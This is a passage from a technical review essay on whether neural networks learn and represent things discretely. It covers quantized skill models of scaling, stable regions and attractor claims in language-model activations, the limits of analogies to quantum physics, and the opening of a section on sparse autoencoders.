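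They explained it with their Geometry model, in which each skill has a direction in weight space and the network's skill level is how far its weights have moved in that direction. The effect depends on the training method. Plain gradient descent adds up the gradients of all the skills, so a rare skill progresses slowly from the start. Some methods instead use only the sign of each weight's total gradient. Suppose a common skill contributes 0.9 to that total and a rare one contributes −0.1. The total is positive, so the step helps the common skill. Once the common skill is nearly complete and contributes only 0.02, the total is −0.08, and the step helps the rare one. Adam, the standard method for training language models, falls between these two cases.

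In the simplest version, the Domino model, the network learns skills one after another and spends the same time on each. The loss then falls with training steps as S^(−α), rather than as S^(−α/(1+α)). In parity experiments with the most effective settings of Adam, the measured exponents usually lay between these two exponents.

Published results for language models do not settle the matter either. The Chinchilla study gave a size exponent of about 0.34. From that value, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the Domino model predicts 0.34. The original estimate of the data exponent was 0.28, closer to the quantization model's prediction, but a later reanalysis gave 0.37, closer to the Domino model's.

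The Domino effect changes when skills are learned, but the skills are still separate. The Geometry model is a more serious rival to the quantization model because its skill levels vary continuously. When there are more skills than weights, the skills' directions have to overlap. Some skills then improve and later get worse, and others never get beyond a low level. If skill frequencies are proportional to 1/k, the quantization model predicts that size has no power-law effect, while simulations of the Geometry model with 1,000 skills gave an exponent of 0.34. That matches the Chinchilla figure, although nothing in the simulations connects them to a real language model.

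It is easier to study how skills depend on one another in language models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights on 53 simple tasks and 38 composites of them, and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. One composite turns "run" into "RUNNING", which combines changing the verb form with writing in capitals.

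Models learned skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and complex reasoning came late. Composite tasks usually followed their components, which fits the idea of prerequisites Minniti and colleagues added to the theory.

This order could arise without discrete skills. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 70% of the time, and the steps succeed independently, it completes both only 49% of the time. The composite task will therefore pass a 50% threshold after its components, even if accuracy improves smoothly on all of them. The consistent order also disappeared when Emmy Liu and colleagues defined learning as reaching a certain fraction of the model's own best accuracy on the task. The same tasks may therefore be harder across models even if models don't acquire each one at a definite moment.

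### Hidden progress and the choice of measure

Another objection is that a network may be improving long before its performance jumps. Naidu and colleagues detected intermediate results, such as carry bits, while the loss was still almost flat. One reply is that the carry bits are themselves quanta that the network learns before the skill that uses them. This fits the staircase in the NAND tasks, but the reply needs evidence that the intermediate results also appear abruptly. If every gradual improvement counts as a series of smaller quanta, no experiment could show that a skill is continuous. A more modest reply is that quanta describe only a network's performance, which can jump even though the weights change gradually. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far their picture extends to complex skills that develop gradually.

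The jump in performance may be an artefact of how researchers measure it. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), whose objection Michaud and colleagues discuss, suggested this about the sudden abilities reported in large language models. In the number-naming results, the transformer's advantage over the recovered network was 7 percentage points for individual words but 25 points for complete names. A model that improved steadily from the recovered network's level to the transformer's would appear to improve much faster if researchers scored only complete names.

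The objection does not explain the jumps in the parity tasks, because Michaud et al. and Minniti et al. measured them using the loss, which changes continuously as a network becomes more confident in the right answer. But parity is unusually likely to produce jumps, since knowing only some of the relevant bits is useless. In language modelling, the loss changed sharply on some tokens but gradually on most.

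An average can also hide real jumps, as it did with the 64 tasks, so a smooth average does not show that each skill improves smoothly. A more informative experiment would track the loss on narrow groups of examples at many closely spaced points in training, and repeat the run with different random starts. Michaud and colleagues proposed such repeats in experiments that vary model size, because they would show whether a sharp drop remains after averaging across runs or comes from chance differences between them.

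### Where a quantum is stored

Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as "an indivisible computational module", which suggests an identifiable part of the network. But their equations use only the list of quanta the network has learned. Their assumption that each quantum takes up a certain number of weights limits how many quanta fit, but does not specify which weights each one uses. Quanta could therefore share weights, much as the memories in a Hopfield network share connections.

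The gradient clusters do not show where in the network the quanta are either. Two predictions with similar gradients would improve with the same changes to the weights, but those changes could be spread across the whole network. Michaud and colleagues describe the clusters as examples of skills for further study, not as explanations of how the model performs them. Even a skill that a network acquires in one jump may therefore be impossible to remove without damaging others.

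Minniti and colleagues state that several quanta may share weights or lie in superposition. Deleting all the links between the separate parts of their recovered network lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points. But they designed that network to have separate parts, so the result shows how the recovered network works and not how the transformer does. They say that applying the method to less structured tasks will require checking whether the same quanta appear in different training runs and whether interventions on the recovered network reflect mechanisms in the original one.

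## Stable regions in a trained model's activations

Even if a network acquires a skill in a single jump, its activations could still vary smoothly. Researchers have looked for discrete states mainly by changing activations a little at a time and measuring the effect on the output.

### The interpolation test

Janiak and colleagues ran a model on two prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. If A and B are the two recorded activations, then A + α(B − A) equals A when α is 0, B when α is 1, and a mixture of the two in between. The researchers reran the first prompt with this mixture in place of A, for 50 values of α, and measured how far the output moved:

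d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F stands for the remaining layers. Its output is the residual stream after the last layer, before the model converts it into next-token probabilities. Dividing d(α) by d(1) gives a relative distance that runs from 0 to 1.

If the curve is a straight line, equal steps in α add equal amounts to the distance. If it is flat, jumps, and is then flat again, small changes near either prompt's real activation hardly affect the output. For example, if the relative distance is 0.02 at α = 0.4 and 0.98 at α = 0.6, then 96% of the change happens in a fifth of the path. Janiak and colleagues interpret such a curve as two stable regions with a boundary between them, where "stable" means only that the output hardly changes within a region.

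A straight line is harder to interpret, because a model with no stable regions also produces one, as does almost any smooth function over a short enough step. Janiak and colleagues take it as a sign that both prompts lie in the same region. If that region is flat, the total change should be small, but dividing by d(1) hides its size. Interpreting the curve therefore also requires the undivided distance.

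The path could also cause part of a jump. If A and B are perpendicular and equally long, their midpoint is 29% shorter than either, and the mixture's direction changes twice as fast there as at the ends. Because transformers rescale activations before using them, the output might change fastest in the middle for this reason alone. An untrained model has the same geometry, so it serves as a control.

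### Sharper boundaries with training and size

The first examples were six handwritten pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. When one prompt ended "the street was very" and the other "the street was in", the curve was flat, jumped, then was flat again. When the endings were "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was nearly straight. For the dissimilar pairs, the model's preference between the two prompts' top predictions changed similarly to the distance.

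Janiak and colleagues then tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. In models with random weights, the curves were nearly straight. They became sharper during training, and were sharper in larger models. The boundaries in the 1-billion-weight OLMo model stopped sharpening earlier than those in the 7-billion-weight one. The jump was smoother, but still clear, when the researchers changed activations after the seventh layer instead of the first.

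A sharper typical curve could mean that the model has more regions or that the existing boundaries have become narrower. To look for both, Janiak and colleagues mapped two-dimensional slices of activation space through three real activations, colouring each point by how similar its output was to each of theirs. The slices began as smooth gradients of colour, but with training they became solid patches with increasingly thin borders. A few slices also showed possible signs of regions splitting. Because the maps compare each output with three others, they also make it less likely that the output was changing along the flat parts of the curves while staying at a constant distance from the first prompt's output.

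The link between regions and meaning is less certain. In larger Qwen2 models, the curves for similar and dissimilar prompts differed less, perhaps because a more capable model distinguishes even similar prompts. The workshop abstract *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) claims only that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions".

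Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found flat responses in six model families, including Gemma-2-9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026). They rotated activations in chosen directions instead of moving from one prompt to another, so the Gemma results may differ because of the test or the version of Gemma.

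### A comparison with linear regions

Networks of ReLU neurons also divide activation space into discrete regions by construction. Within each region, called a linear region or polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the output is a linear function of the input. For example, the function ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) has three linear regions. It is flat below 0, has a slope of 1 between 0 and 1, and has a slope of 2 above 1. Linear regions are not stable, because the output can change steeply inside a region, and crossing a boundary changes the output's slope without making the output jump.

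Stable regions appear to be much larger than linear ones. The neurons in Qwen2 have smooth gates instead of ReLUs, so Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer had a different sign at the two ends of a path. Hundreds or thousands did, although the output suggested that the path crossed only one stable-region boundary. This count underestimates the number of polytope boundaries on the path, because it ignores the other layers and any gate that switches sign and then switches back.

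The two kinds of boundary are related, though. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that neurons in GPT-2 Large switched more often per unit of distance at the point where the output jumped. The increase was moderate and did not appear for a pair of prompts whose curve was nearly straight.

### Where the flatness comes from

Researchers first looked for these regions because a network that computes with features in superposition may need to suppress the interference between them. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for signs of this suppression in the smallest GPT-2. They rotated early activations in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until they had rotated a real activation by about 40°, but it started to change immediately when they rotated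 random activations with the same mean and covariance.

Heimersheim and Mendel warned that this might show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations it never normally produces. They also found that the flat stretch was shorter toward another real activation than in a random direction, but Heimersheim later said the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from SAE features. Even those that behaved like real activations in a sensitivity test had no comparable flat region around them. Combining a few well-chosen SAE features therefore does not reproduce whatever places a real activation inside a stable region.

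Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the flatness to the MLPs. The flat stretches disappeared when they held the MLPs' outputs constant along the path, but doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. A version of GPT-2 Large without the usual rescaling step gave almost the same curves as the original, so the turning of the path near its midpoint is not the main cause. The flat stretches also grew gradually, and became flatter with more layers between the change and the measurement.

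A mild nonlinearity in each layer is enough to produce this. Suppose an activation lies a fraction x of the way from A to B, and each layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. A starting value of 0.3 becomes 0.22, 0.12, 0.04 and then 0.005, while 0.7 approaches 1 in the same way and 0.5 stays unchanged. After four layers, about three-quarters of evenly spaced starting values are within 0.05 of 0 or 1. No layer in this example applies a sharp threshold, and the starting activations have no gaps between them.

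Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the boundaries of stable regions are related to features. They rotated an activation towards one candidate feature direction until the output moved by a set amount, then repeated this with mixtures of two directions. If only the overall size of the change mattered, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need the same rotation as either direction alone. If each direction had its own independent threshold, the sine of the angle would have to be 41% larger for the mixture.

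They summarised the results with an exponent p, which is 2 in the first case and infinite in the second. For directions based on concepts such as gender and wealth, the median was 2.3, which corresponds to a sine only about 5% larger. Random directions gave values close to 2. The effect also appeared in the other five model families, but it was much closer to a uniform response than to a set of separate switches. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that inaccurate feature directions would lower the exponent. In a toy model with known features, the true directions gave values between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6.

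### On-off features in a model of 3D shapes

In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported discrete features in Dora-VAE, an autoencoder for 3D shapes. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Dora-VAE compresses each object into 4,096 lists of 64 numbers, each belonging to a point on the object. The researchers encoded 53,000 objects and trained an SAE with 512 directions, which used about eight of them for each list.

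Many SAE features were active within one or more stripes along an axis and inactive elsewhere. This is unexpected because position varies continuously, so three features, one for each axis, might have encoded it. When Miao and colleagues gradually removed a feature that was active mainly at one end of an axis, parts of the object faded from that end and appeared nearer the middle, without sliding through the space between.

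They then removed 16 features from each object, one at a time, in steps of 5%, and measured the error in the rebuilt shape. Across 848,000 removals, the error typically rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. These S-shaped curves were sharper for features whose removal caused more damage overall.

The point at which the error reached half its final value also depended on this impact. It was usually near 50% removal for high-impact features. Low-impact features had two common positions, one earlier and one later, but each feature usually had only one of them.

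The gradient that shapes a feature's direction is strongest on inputs where the feature is strongly present, so Miao and colleagues suspect that a feature gradually specialises in one location during training, which would explain the on-off features. Their explanation for the off-centre transitions, which they call speculative, is that the model moves interference from important features to less important ones, separately for each input. In a check on whether the SAE had caused the shift, a feature's impact accounted for about 19% of the variation in transition points, compared with about 5% for its average strength and 2% for the number of points it was active on. This makes some SAE errors less likely as a cause, but it does not show that the model moves interference.

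An SAE can also turn a continuous quantity into features that look on-off. Suppose a network represents position as a point on a semicircle of radius 1, and an SAE has six directions, spaced every 30° from 15° to 165°. If the SAE keeps only the strongest direction for each point, each direction is active over a 30° range. Within that range, its strength is the cosine of an angle of at most 15°, so it varies only between 0.97 and 1. Everywhere else it is zero.

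Miao and colleagues also trained separate SAEs on different parts of their data and matched up the directions. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was only about 0.30 with 512 directions, and it fell to about 0.21 with 1,024. They suspect there are many ways to tile the same space. If so, the particular regions they found depend partly on the SAE and not only on Dora-VAE.

The S-shaped curves have other possible causes. Dora-VAE adds random noise to its compressed numbers before rebuilding the shape, so training rewards it for ignoring small changes. It also rebuilds a shape by predicting whether each point in space is occupied, which is nearly a yes-or-no output. Both could make the response flat near its ends even if the compressed numbers vary continuously.

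It would help to distinguish these explanations if we plotted each activation vector's projection onto a feature's direction, before the SAE discards the weaker features. If the features are discrete, the values should form two separate groups. Another test would be to interpolate between the activation vectors for neighbouring positions. If position is continuous, part of the object should slide from one place to the other.

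### Claims of attractors and basins

Several recent papers describe attractors in language models, although neither flat output nor clustering shows that activations return after a disturbance.

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds. By layer 24, the activations had clustered by world, although the prompts had few words in common. They calculated each world's "attractor" as the average activation of its prompts, but any set of prompts has an average, even if the model has no attractor. They also fitted a rule that moves activations from the first layer towards their positions at layer 24. They required this rule to shrink distances, so it must have an attractor whether or not the model has one.

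The averages are still useful for recognising a topic. Chytas and Singh used them to block answers about authors whom the model was supposed to forget. On a scale from 0 to 100, overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.7 to 0.5 in the easiest version of the task and to 19.5 in the hardest, while the score for general usefulness fell by at most 1.5 points. This shows that the clusters are well separated, but not that activations return to them. The number of clusters also depends on the data. English prompts formed two clusters when they came from two datasets with different styles.

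Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, apply the idea to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. They define a hallucination basin as a ball around the average activation for uninformative prompts such as "Hello". If every layer in a block moves activations closer to the centre, any activation that enters the ball stays inside it throughout the block. For example, if each of ten layers shortens the distance by 20%, 11% of it remains at the end. The proof assumes that every layer shortens the distance, which has to be checked by measuring real models.

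Cherukuri and Varshney found that the separation between factual and hallucinated answers in several open models depends on the task. It can be clearer for questions with a single correct answer, while the two kinds of answer often overlap for summaries and common misconceptions. They also report that pushing factual activations towards a basin makes hallucination more likely. This shows that moving activations in that direction affects the answer, but to test whether the basin attracts them, researchers would also have to stop pushing and see where the activations go.

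*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) comes closer to a disturbance test. Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 27 of the prompts produced both correct and hallucinated answers. Akarlar then swapped activations between correct and hallucinated runs on the same prompt. At the most effective layer for each direction, a swap turned a correct run into a hallucinated one in 87.5% of trials, but turned a hallucinated run into a correct one in only 33.3%. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

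But without any swap, sampling again on the test prompts produced a correct answer only 10.4% of the time. If most of the other answers were hallucinated, any disturbance that effectively resampled the answer would turn most correct runs into hallucinated ones. Akarlar compares both swap rates with this 10.4%, but the corruption rate should be compared with how often the model hallucinates when sampled again. A fair test would also swap activations from unrelated prompts into correct runs, to measure how much corruption disturbance alone causes.

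Each setting also had only 24 trials, and three reports of the correction rate for the same layer and step give 12.5%, 29.2% and 33.3%, or three, seven and eight successes. Akarlar claims that correction needs sustained intervention, because the rate rose from 12.5% with one swap to 33.3% with four, but the three reports for a single swap differ by just as much. The first generated word also stays in the text after a swap and continues to influence the answer, so the model could keep giving a false answer because of what it has already written, even if no layer restores the old activation.

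The most direct evidence of attraction comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They studied versions of Llama, OLMo and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion weights. They moved activations around circles and measured how fast the activations a few layers later changed. On a circle through two natural activations, this speed was low near each of them and high in between, forming a barrier. Artificial activations with similar overall statistics also lay in low-speed areas, but had no barrier between them. When a natural pair was compared with an artificial one, the natural pair had the higher barrier between 94% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the model.

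Finlayson and colleagues also inserted artificial activations and followed them through later layers. At many layers, the artificial activations became shorter while natural ones grew moderately. After more layers, the artificial activations grew similarly to natural ones. This suggests that the layers move unusual activations towards a more natural region, but the researchers measured only length, so the result does not show that an activation pushed away from a particular natural state returns to that same state.

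The barriers also helped to control the model. To make Llama switch from English to Chinese, the researchers added a fixed direction to its activations, choosing the strength separately for each one so that the shifted activation landed where the speed was lowest. On web text, the model's most likely next token was Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a single strength tuned in advance. On Wikipedia text, the figures were 69.1% and 68.1%. Locating the low-speed area therefore helps to predict behaviour, although a well-chosen fixed strength does nearly as well.

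### Testing for discrete activations

In the example with 3x² − 2x³, activations that start out evenly spaced gather near the two ends only in later layers, so a representation could be continuous in one layer and almost discrete in another.

Researchers would have to examine a model's activations on ordinary text, not only artificial mixtures, to find out whether real activations have gaps. For English and Chinese, they could measure where natural activations fall along the direction between the two languages, including activations from texts that mix them. Two groups with almost nothing in between would be evidence that the activations are discrete. If mixed texts filled the middle but the output still jumped at one point, only the model's response would be discrete. The choice of texts matters because a sample of purely English and purely Chinese documents could produce a gap by itself.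 Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a continuous surface.

A test of return would disturb a natural activation slightly and compare it at every later layer with the same activation from an undisturbed run. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the test should divide the distance between the two by the typical distance between unrelated activations at the same layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim's curves come close to this test because they show mixtures moving relatively nearer to one of the original prompts. But a relative measure can improve while the disturbance grows. If a mixture is 3 units from prompt A's activation and 7 from prompt B's, and at a later layer 4 from A's and 76 from B's, its distance from A's falls from 30% to 5% of the total, even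 though it has moved farther from A's.

The jumps could also reflect the model's task, because predicting the next token means choosing among separate options. Suppose a model's score for one token minus its score for another falls steadily from 10 to −10 along the path. If only these two tokens are possible, the probability of the first is 98% when α is 0.3 and 2% when it is 0.7. Converting scores into probabilities cannot explain the results of Janiak and colleagues, who measured distance before that step. However, training could lead earlier layers to settle on one option.

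Researchers could separate the effects of meaning and prediction by comparing unrelated prompts that lead to the same next-token probabilities with closely related prompts that lead to different ones. Boundaries should appear mainly between the related prompts if they come from choosing a token, and mainly between the unrelated prompts, at least in the middle layers, if they separate meanings. Researchers could also train the same kind of transformer to output a continuous number, such as a temperature, and repeat the interpolation, because any sharp boundaries in that model could not come from choosing a token.

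## How far the comparison with quantized energy in physics holds

Sudden jumps in training, features that take up simple fractions of a dimension, and sharp boundaries between a model's responses can all be compared to quantum physics, in which an electron in an atom can have only certain energies. Some of the comparisons researchers have made are based on shared equations, while others are based only on graphs that look alike.

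### A particle in a box

Quantum mechanics describes a particle as a wave. If two walls a distance L apart confine the particle, the wave must fall to zero at both walls, so a whole number n of half-wavelengths has to fit between them. The wavelength is therefore 2L/n. A particle's momentum is Planck's constant h divided by its wavelength, or nh/(2L), and its energy is the momentum squared divided by twice its mass m. This gives

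Eₙ = n²h²/(8mL²)

The three lowest energies of an electron in a box one nanometre wide are about 0.38, 1.50 and 3.38 electronvolts, and measuring its energy never gives 1 electronvolt. The lowest energy of a one-gram marble in a ten-centimetre box is about 5 × 10⁻⁶³ joules, so the gaps between its energies are far too small to notice.

This is quantization for four reasons. A governing equation determines the possible waves, and only those that fit between the walls are allowed. The energies form a fixed list, or spectrum, that physicists can calculate before any experiment. Planck's constant, h, sets the scale of the gaps. Energies between the levels are forbidden, not just rare or hard to reach.

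A guitar string has only some of these properties. Its ends are fixed, so it vibrates only at certain frequencies, but each vibration can have any amount of energy, depending on how hard the string is plucked. Confining a wave therefore doesn't by itself quantize its energy.

The word "superposition" also means something different in quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a combination of several energy levels, but measuring its energy gives only one of them. In a neural network, features in superposition share dimensions, and reading the activations does not reduce them to a single feature.

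### Energy levels and the quantum Hall effect

The "energy level" jumps that Elhage and colleagues described in the toy model were jumps in a feature's dimensionality. The loss would be a more natural counterpart to energy because training lowers it, but it is a property of the whole network, not of a single feature. Dimensionalities also pass through the values between levels, as in the two-feature example.

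Elhage and colleagues also mentioned the fractional quantum Hall effect, which occurs in a thin layer of electrons at very low temperature in a strong magnetic field. A current along the layer produces a voltage across it, and the voltage divided by the current is the Hall resistance. As the field changes, this resistance stays constant over some ranges, called plateaus, and changes between them. The plateaus are at h/(νe²), where h is Planck's constant, e is the electron's charge, and ν is a whole number or a fraction such as 1/3 or 2/5.

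In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues estimated the average number of dimensions per feature by dividing the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared lengths of all the feature vectors. As the features became sparser, this quantity plateaued near 1 and later near ½. They wrote that this "very vaguely resembles" the Hall effect.

The resemblance does not go much further. Constants of nature fix the Hall plateaus, and the whole-number plateaus agree between different samples to about one part in a billion. But the toy model's average depends on the lengths of the vectors. In the regular pentagon, where each vector has a squared length of 1.37, the average is 2/(5 × 1.37), or 0.29, although each feature's dimensionality is exactly 2/5. Almost all the Hall fractions have odd denominators because of the quantum rules for identical electrons, while the toy model's fractions include 1/2,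 3/4 and 3/8.

### Charges on a sphere

The comparison with the Thomson problem has a firmer basis. The problem is to place N equal charges on a sphere to minimise their energy, the sum of 1/r over all pairs, where r is the distance between the two charges. *An overview of the fractional-order gradient descent method and its applications* (2026) traces the problem to the atomic model that J. J. Thomson proposed in 1904. For 12 charges, the lowest-energy arrangement is a regular icosahedron, and the paper reports finding it numerically with gradient descent and a variant of that method.

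Four charges on a sphere of radius 1 have an energy of 4/√2 + 2/2 = 3.83 when they form a square around the equator, and 3.67 when they form a tetrahedron. If two opposite corners of the square move up and the other two move down by the same amount, the energy falls continuously until the square becomes a tetrahedron. The charges can therefore have any energy between 3.67 and 3.83, but only the tetrahedron is stable.

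Elhage and colleagues derived a similar problem from the toy model by assuming that only one feature is active at a time, all features are equally important, and all biases are zero. They also assumed that a fixed number of features have vectors of length 1 and that the network drops the rest. The part of the loss that depends on the arrangement is then proportional to the sum of ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² over all pairs of features.

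This link helps explain why Elhage and colleagues found antiprisms among the features in the toy model. For eight charges, the square antiprism has an energy of 19.68, slightly lower than the cube's 19.74.

In Thomson's problem, charges repel each other at every distance, but in the reduced problem two features at 90° or more do not interfere. The square, the tetrahedron and every arrangement on the path between them therefore have zero energy in the reduced problem. This makes it less discrete than Thomson's for small numbers of features, and something else, such as inputs with several active features, has to select one shape. The pentagons in the toy model also violate two of the assumptions, since their vectors are longer than 1 and their biases are negative.

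### Phase changes and free energy

Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change. Physicists often use the term more strictly, for a discontinuity that arises only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Elhage and colleagues also loosely compare the different arrangements of features to the many crystal forms of ice.

A first-order phase change is a closer comparison. Ice and liquid water each have a free energy that varies smoothly with temperature, and the stable form switches where the two curves cross. Likewise, as sparsity changes, the loss curves of two arrangements in the toy model cross. Water can also stay liquid below its freezing point, where the liquid is metastable. Similarly, training of the five-feature model sometimes stopped at a worse arrangement, and Elhage and colleagues used these runs to confirm that the loss curves crossed.

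The free energy in singular learning theory is the same mathematical object as in statistical physics. The probability that a system at temperature T is in a state of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. For the Bayesian learner that Chen and colleagues study, the probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its loss on n samples. The two formulas match if nL replaces E/kT, so collecting more data has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier comparison with statistical physics misapplied a standard approximation, which assumes that the loss rises quadratically in every direction around a minimum. Singular learning theory also covers minima with flat directions.

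The match extends to equipartition, the rule in classical physics that each direction in which the energy rises quadratically adds ½kT to the average energy. In singular learning theory, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the learning coefficient λ. In simple cases, the learner's average loss is about λ/n above the minimum, where n is the number of training examples.

The free-energy comparison is exact, but it is a comparison with classical physics, because equipartition assumes that energy varies continuously. Equipartition fails for the radiation from hot objects, the problem for which Planck introduced quanta in 1900, because a vibration with widely spaced energy levels takes up less energy than the rule predicts. If a network's losses were quantized like energy, the contribution of ½ per direction should fail in a similar way.

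### Planck's quanta and learned skills

In Planck's theory, energy at a frequency f comes in equal units of hf. The quanta of Michaud and colleagues lower the loss by different amounts. In the earlier example with α = 1, the average loss is 1 bit before the network learns any skills, then 0.39, 0.24 and 0.17 bits after it learns the first, second and third. Someone who knew how often each skill is needed could calculate these levels before training. How often each skill is needed depends on the data, so a different collection of text would give different levels.

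Michaud and colleagues exclude partly learned skills by assumption, as do Minniti and colleagues. Neither theory explains why a half-learned skill should be impossible.

Michaud and colleagues also compare quanta to genes, which may be a better analogy. They borrow the terms for traits that depend on one gene or many, calling a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on several. Genes are discrete units with unequal effects, and a trait that depends on many of them can vary almost smoothly.

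A model in the style of physics can also have an exact law while its skill levels vary continuously. Liu and colleagues' *Physics of Skill Learning* describes a Resource model, in which skills compete for a network's weights. If u is the fraction of a skill that the network has not yet learned and p is the skill's frequency, u^(1/p) is the same for every skill at any given moment. Suppose one skill is ten times as common as another. When the network has learned 99% of the common skill, the unlearned fraction of the rare one is 0.01^0.1 ≈ 0.63, so the network has learned about 37% of it.

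### Sorting the comparisons

| Comparison | Counterpart of energy | What sets the spacing | Values in between | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | Loss times sample size | The shape of the loss | Possible but improbable | Derivation |
| Thomson problem | Loss from interference | The number of features and dimensions | Possible, and sometimes free | Derivation, under the stated assumptions |
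| First-order phase change | Lowest achievable loss | The losses of the competing arrangements | Possible but usually costly | Derivation for a given list of arrangements |
| Learning quanta | Average loss | How often the data require each skill | Excluded by assumption | Useful model |
| Energy-level jumps | Dimensionality of a feature | How many features share a group of dimensions | Crossed quickly | Resemblance |
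| Quantum Hall effect | None; average dimensions per feature corresponds to resistance | The arrangement and lengths of the vectors | Crossed as sparsity changes | Resemblance |

None of these comparisons has all four properties of the particle in a box. A stricter comparison would require calculating the allowed values from the task and the network's design before training, then showing that networks cannot take any others.

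Some work does predict loss values in advance. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, the singular values of the data determine the heights of the loss plateaus. The losses that Chen and colleagues calculated for their polygons also matched plateaus during training. However, when gradient descent takes small enough steps, the loss passes through every value between two plateaus. The scale of the losses depends on the data, so if the features ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the polygons' losses would be four times as large. Chen and colleagues describe their list of critical points as partial, so it is not a complete spectrum.

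Predictions for larger toy models are weaker. The counting rule for dimensionality allows 3/5 as well as 2/5, so Elhage and colleagues had to train networks to find out which fractions occur.

Ivanov and colleagues make the strongest claim for the comparison, writing that the parallels with quantum mechanics are "not mere analogies" because "the mathematical structures are identical". In their theory, each group of features corresponds to an eigenvalue of the matrix F, just as the possible energies in quantum mechanics are the eigenvalues of an operator.

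The theory shares mathematics with quantum physics, but that mathematics does not quantize anything by itself. Every symmetric matrix has a list of eigenvalues, and those of F can take any nonnegative value. An opposed pair has an eigenvalue of 2 if its vectors have length 1, and 2.42 if they have length 1.1. According to the theory's equations, the eigenvalues change continuously during training.

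A network could also contain features that lie between two groups and still use nearly all its capacity. Suppose half of a feature's squared length lies in a triangle's plane, where F has an eigenvalue of 3/2, and half lies along a pair's axis, where the eigenvalue is 2. That feature's dimensionality would be only 2% below its upper limit.

The best argument for the analogy is that quantum mechanics also starts from a continuous equation. An electron in a box has discrete energies only because the walls restrict its wave, much as a shortage of dimensions restricts how features can be arranged. In both cases, researchers can derive the special solutions on paper and then find them in experiments.

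A particle in a box has no state with a definite energy between two levels, whereas a network with weights halfway between two polygons is a valid network that usually just has a higher loss. A smooth loss with several minima is enough to explain the discrete shapes in the toy model, and a comparison with quantum mechanics adds no prediction. This objection seems decisive for the toy model, and language models offer even less support for the analogy, since no one has found a fixed set of values in them.

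### Crystals and packings

Classical physics has closer analogies. Carbon atoms can form graphite or diamond, and diamond lasts at room temperature although graphite has a lower free energy. Intermediate structures are possible, but they require so much energy that diamond practically never changes into graphite. Similarly, six features can form a hexagon or remain in a pentagon with a higher loss.

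Packing problems also suggest what could happen in larger networks. *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem* (Amore, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for stable arrangements of up to 150 charges. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with the number of charges, faster than earlier studies had reported, and the average energy gap between arrangements shrinks exponentially. An earlier study discussed there had found fewer than 3,000 stable arrangements of 180 charges, but estimated that there were about 30,000.

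This variety need not make good arrangements hard to find. *Efficient Searches for Low-Energy Structures in Clusters with Thousands of Particles* (2026) notes that relatively short paths connect the local minima of the Thomson problem to the lowest one. But the variety does make the arrangements harder to recognise as discrete, because their energies are so close together.

Features that form small separate groups can take fewer shapes, but there are still many ways to assign features to the groups. For example, 60 features can form 30 opposed pairs in about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways. These pairings all have the same loss if the features are identical, but slightly different losses if the features differ slightly in frequency or importance. No realistic measurement could distinguish so many closely spaced losses from a continuous range.

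## Features as units of description

Elhage and colleagues knew their toy model's features in advance. For a language model, researchers have to extract candidate features from the activations, and these might be real units or products of the extraction method.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, name three properties that a set of real units should have. The set should be unique, so that the same features appear whatever settings a researcher picks; atomic, so that no feature divides into simpler ones; and complete, so that together the features account for the activations. A fourth requirement is that each feature have a causal role, so that changing it changes the model's behaviour as its description predicts. Without this requirement, a list could be unique, atomic and complete and still describe patterns that the model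 never uses.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE turns an activation h into a list z of F coefficients, then rebuilds the activation from them:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ is often a ReLU, and the F columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, each with length 1. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

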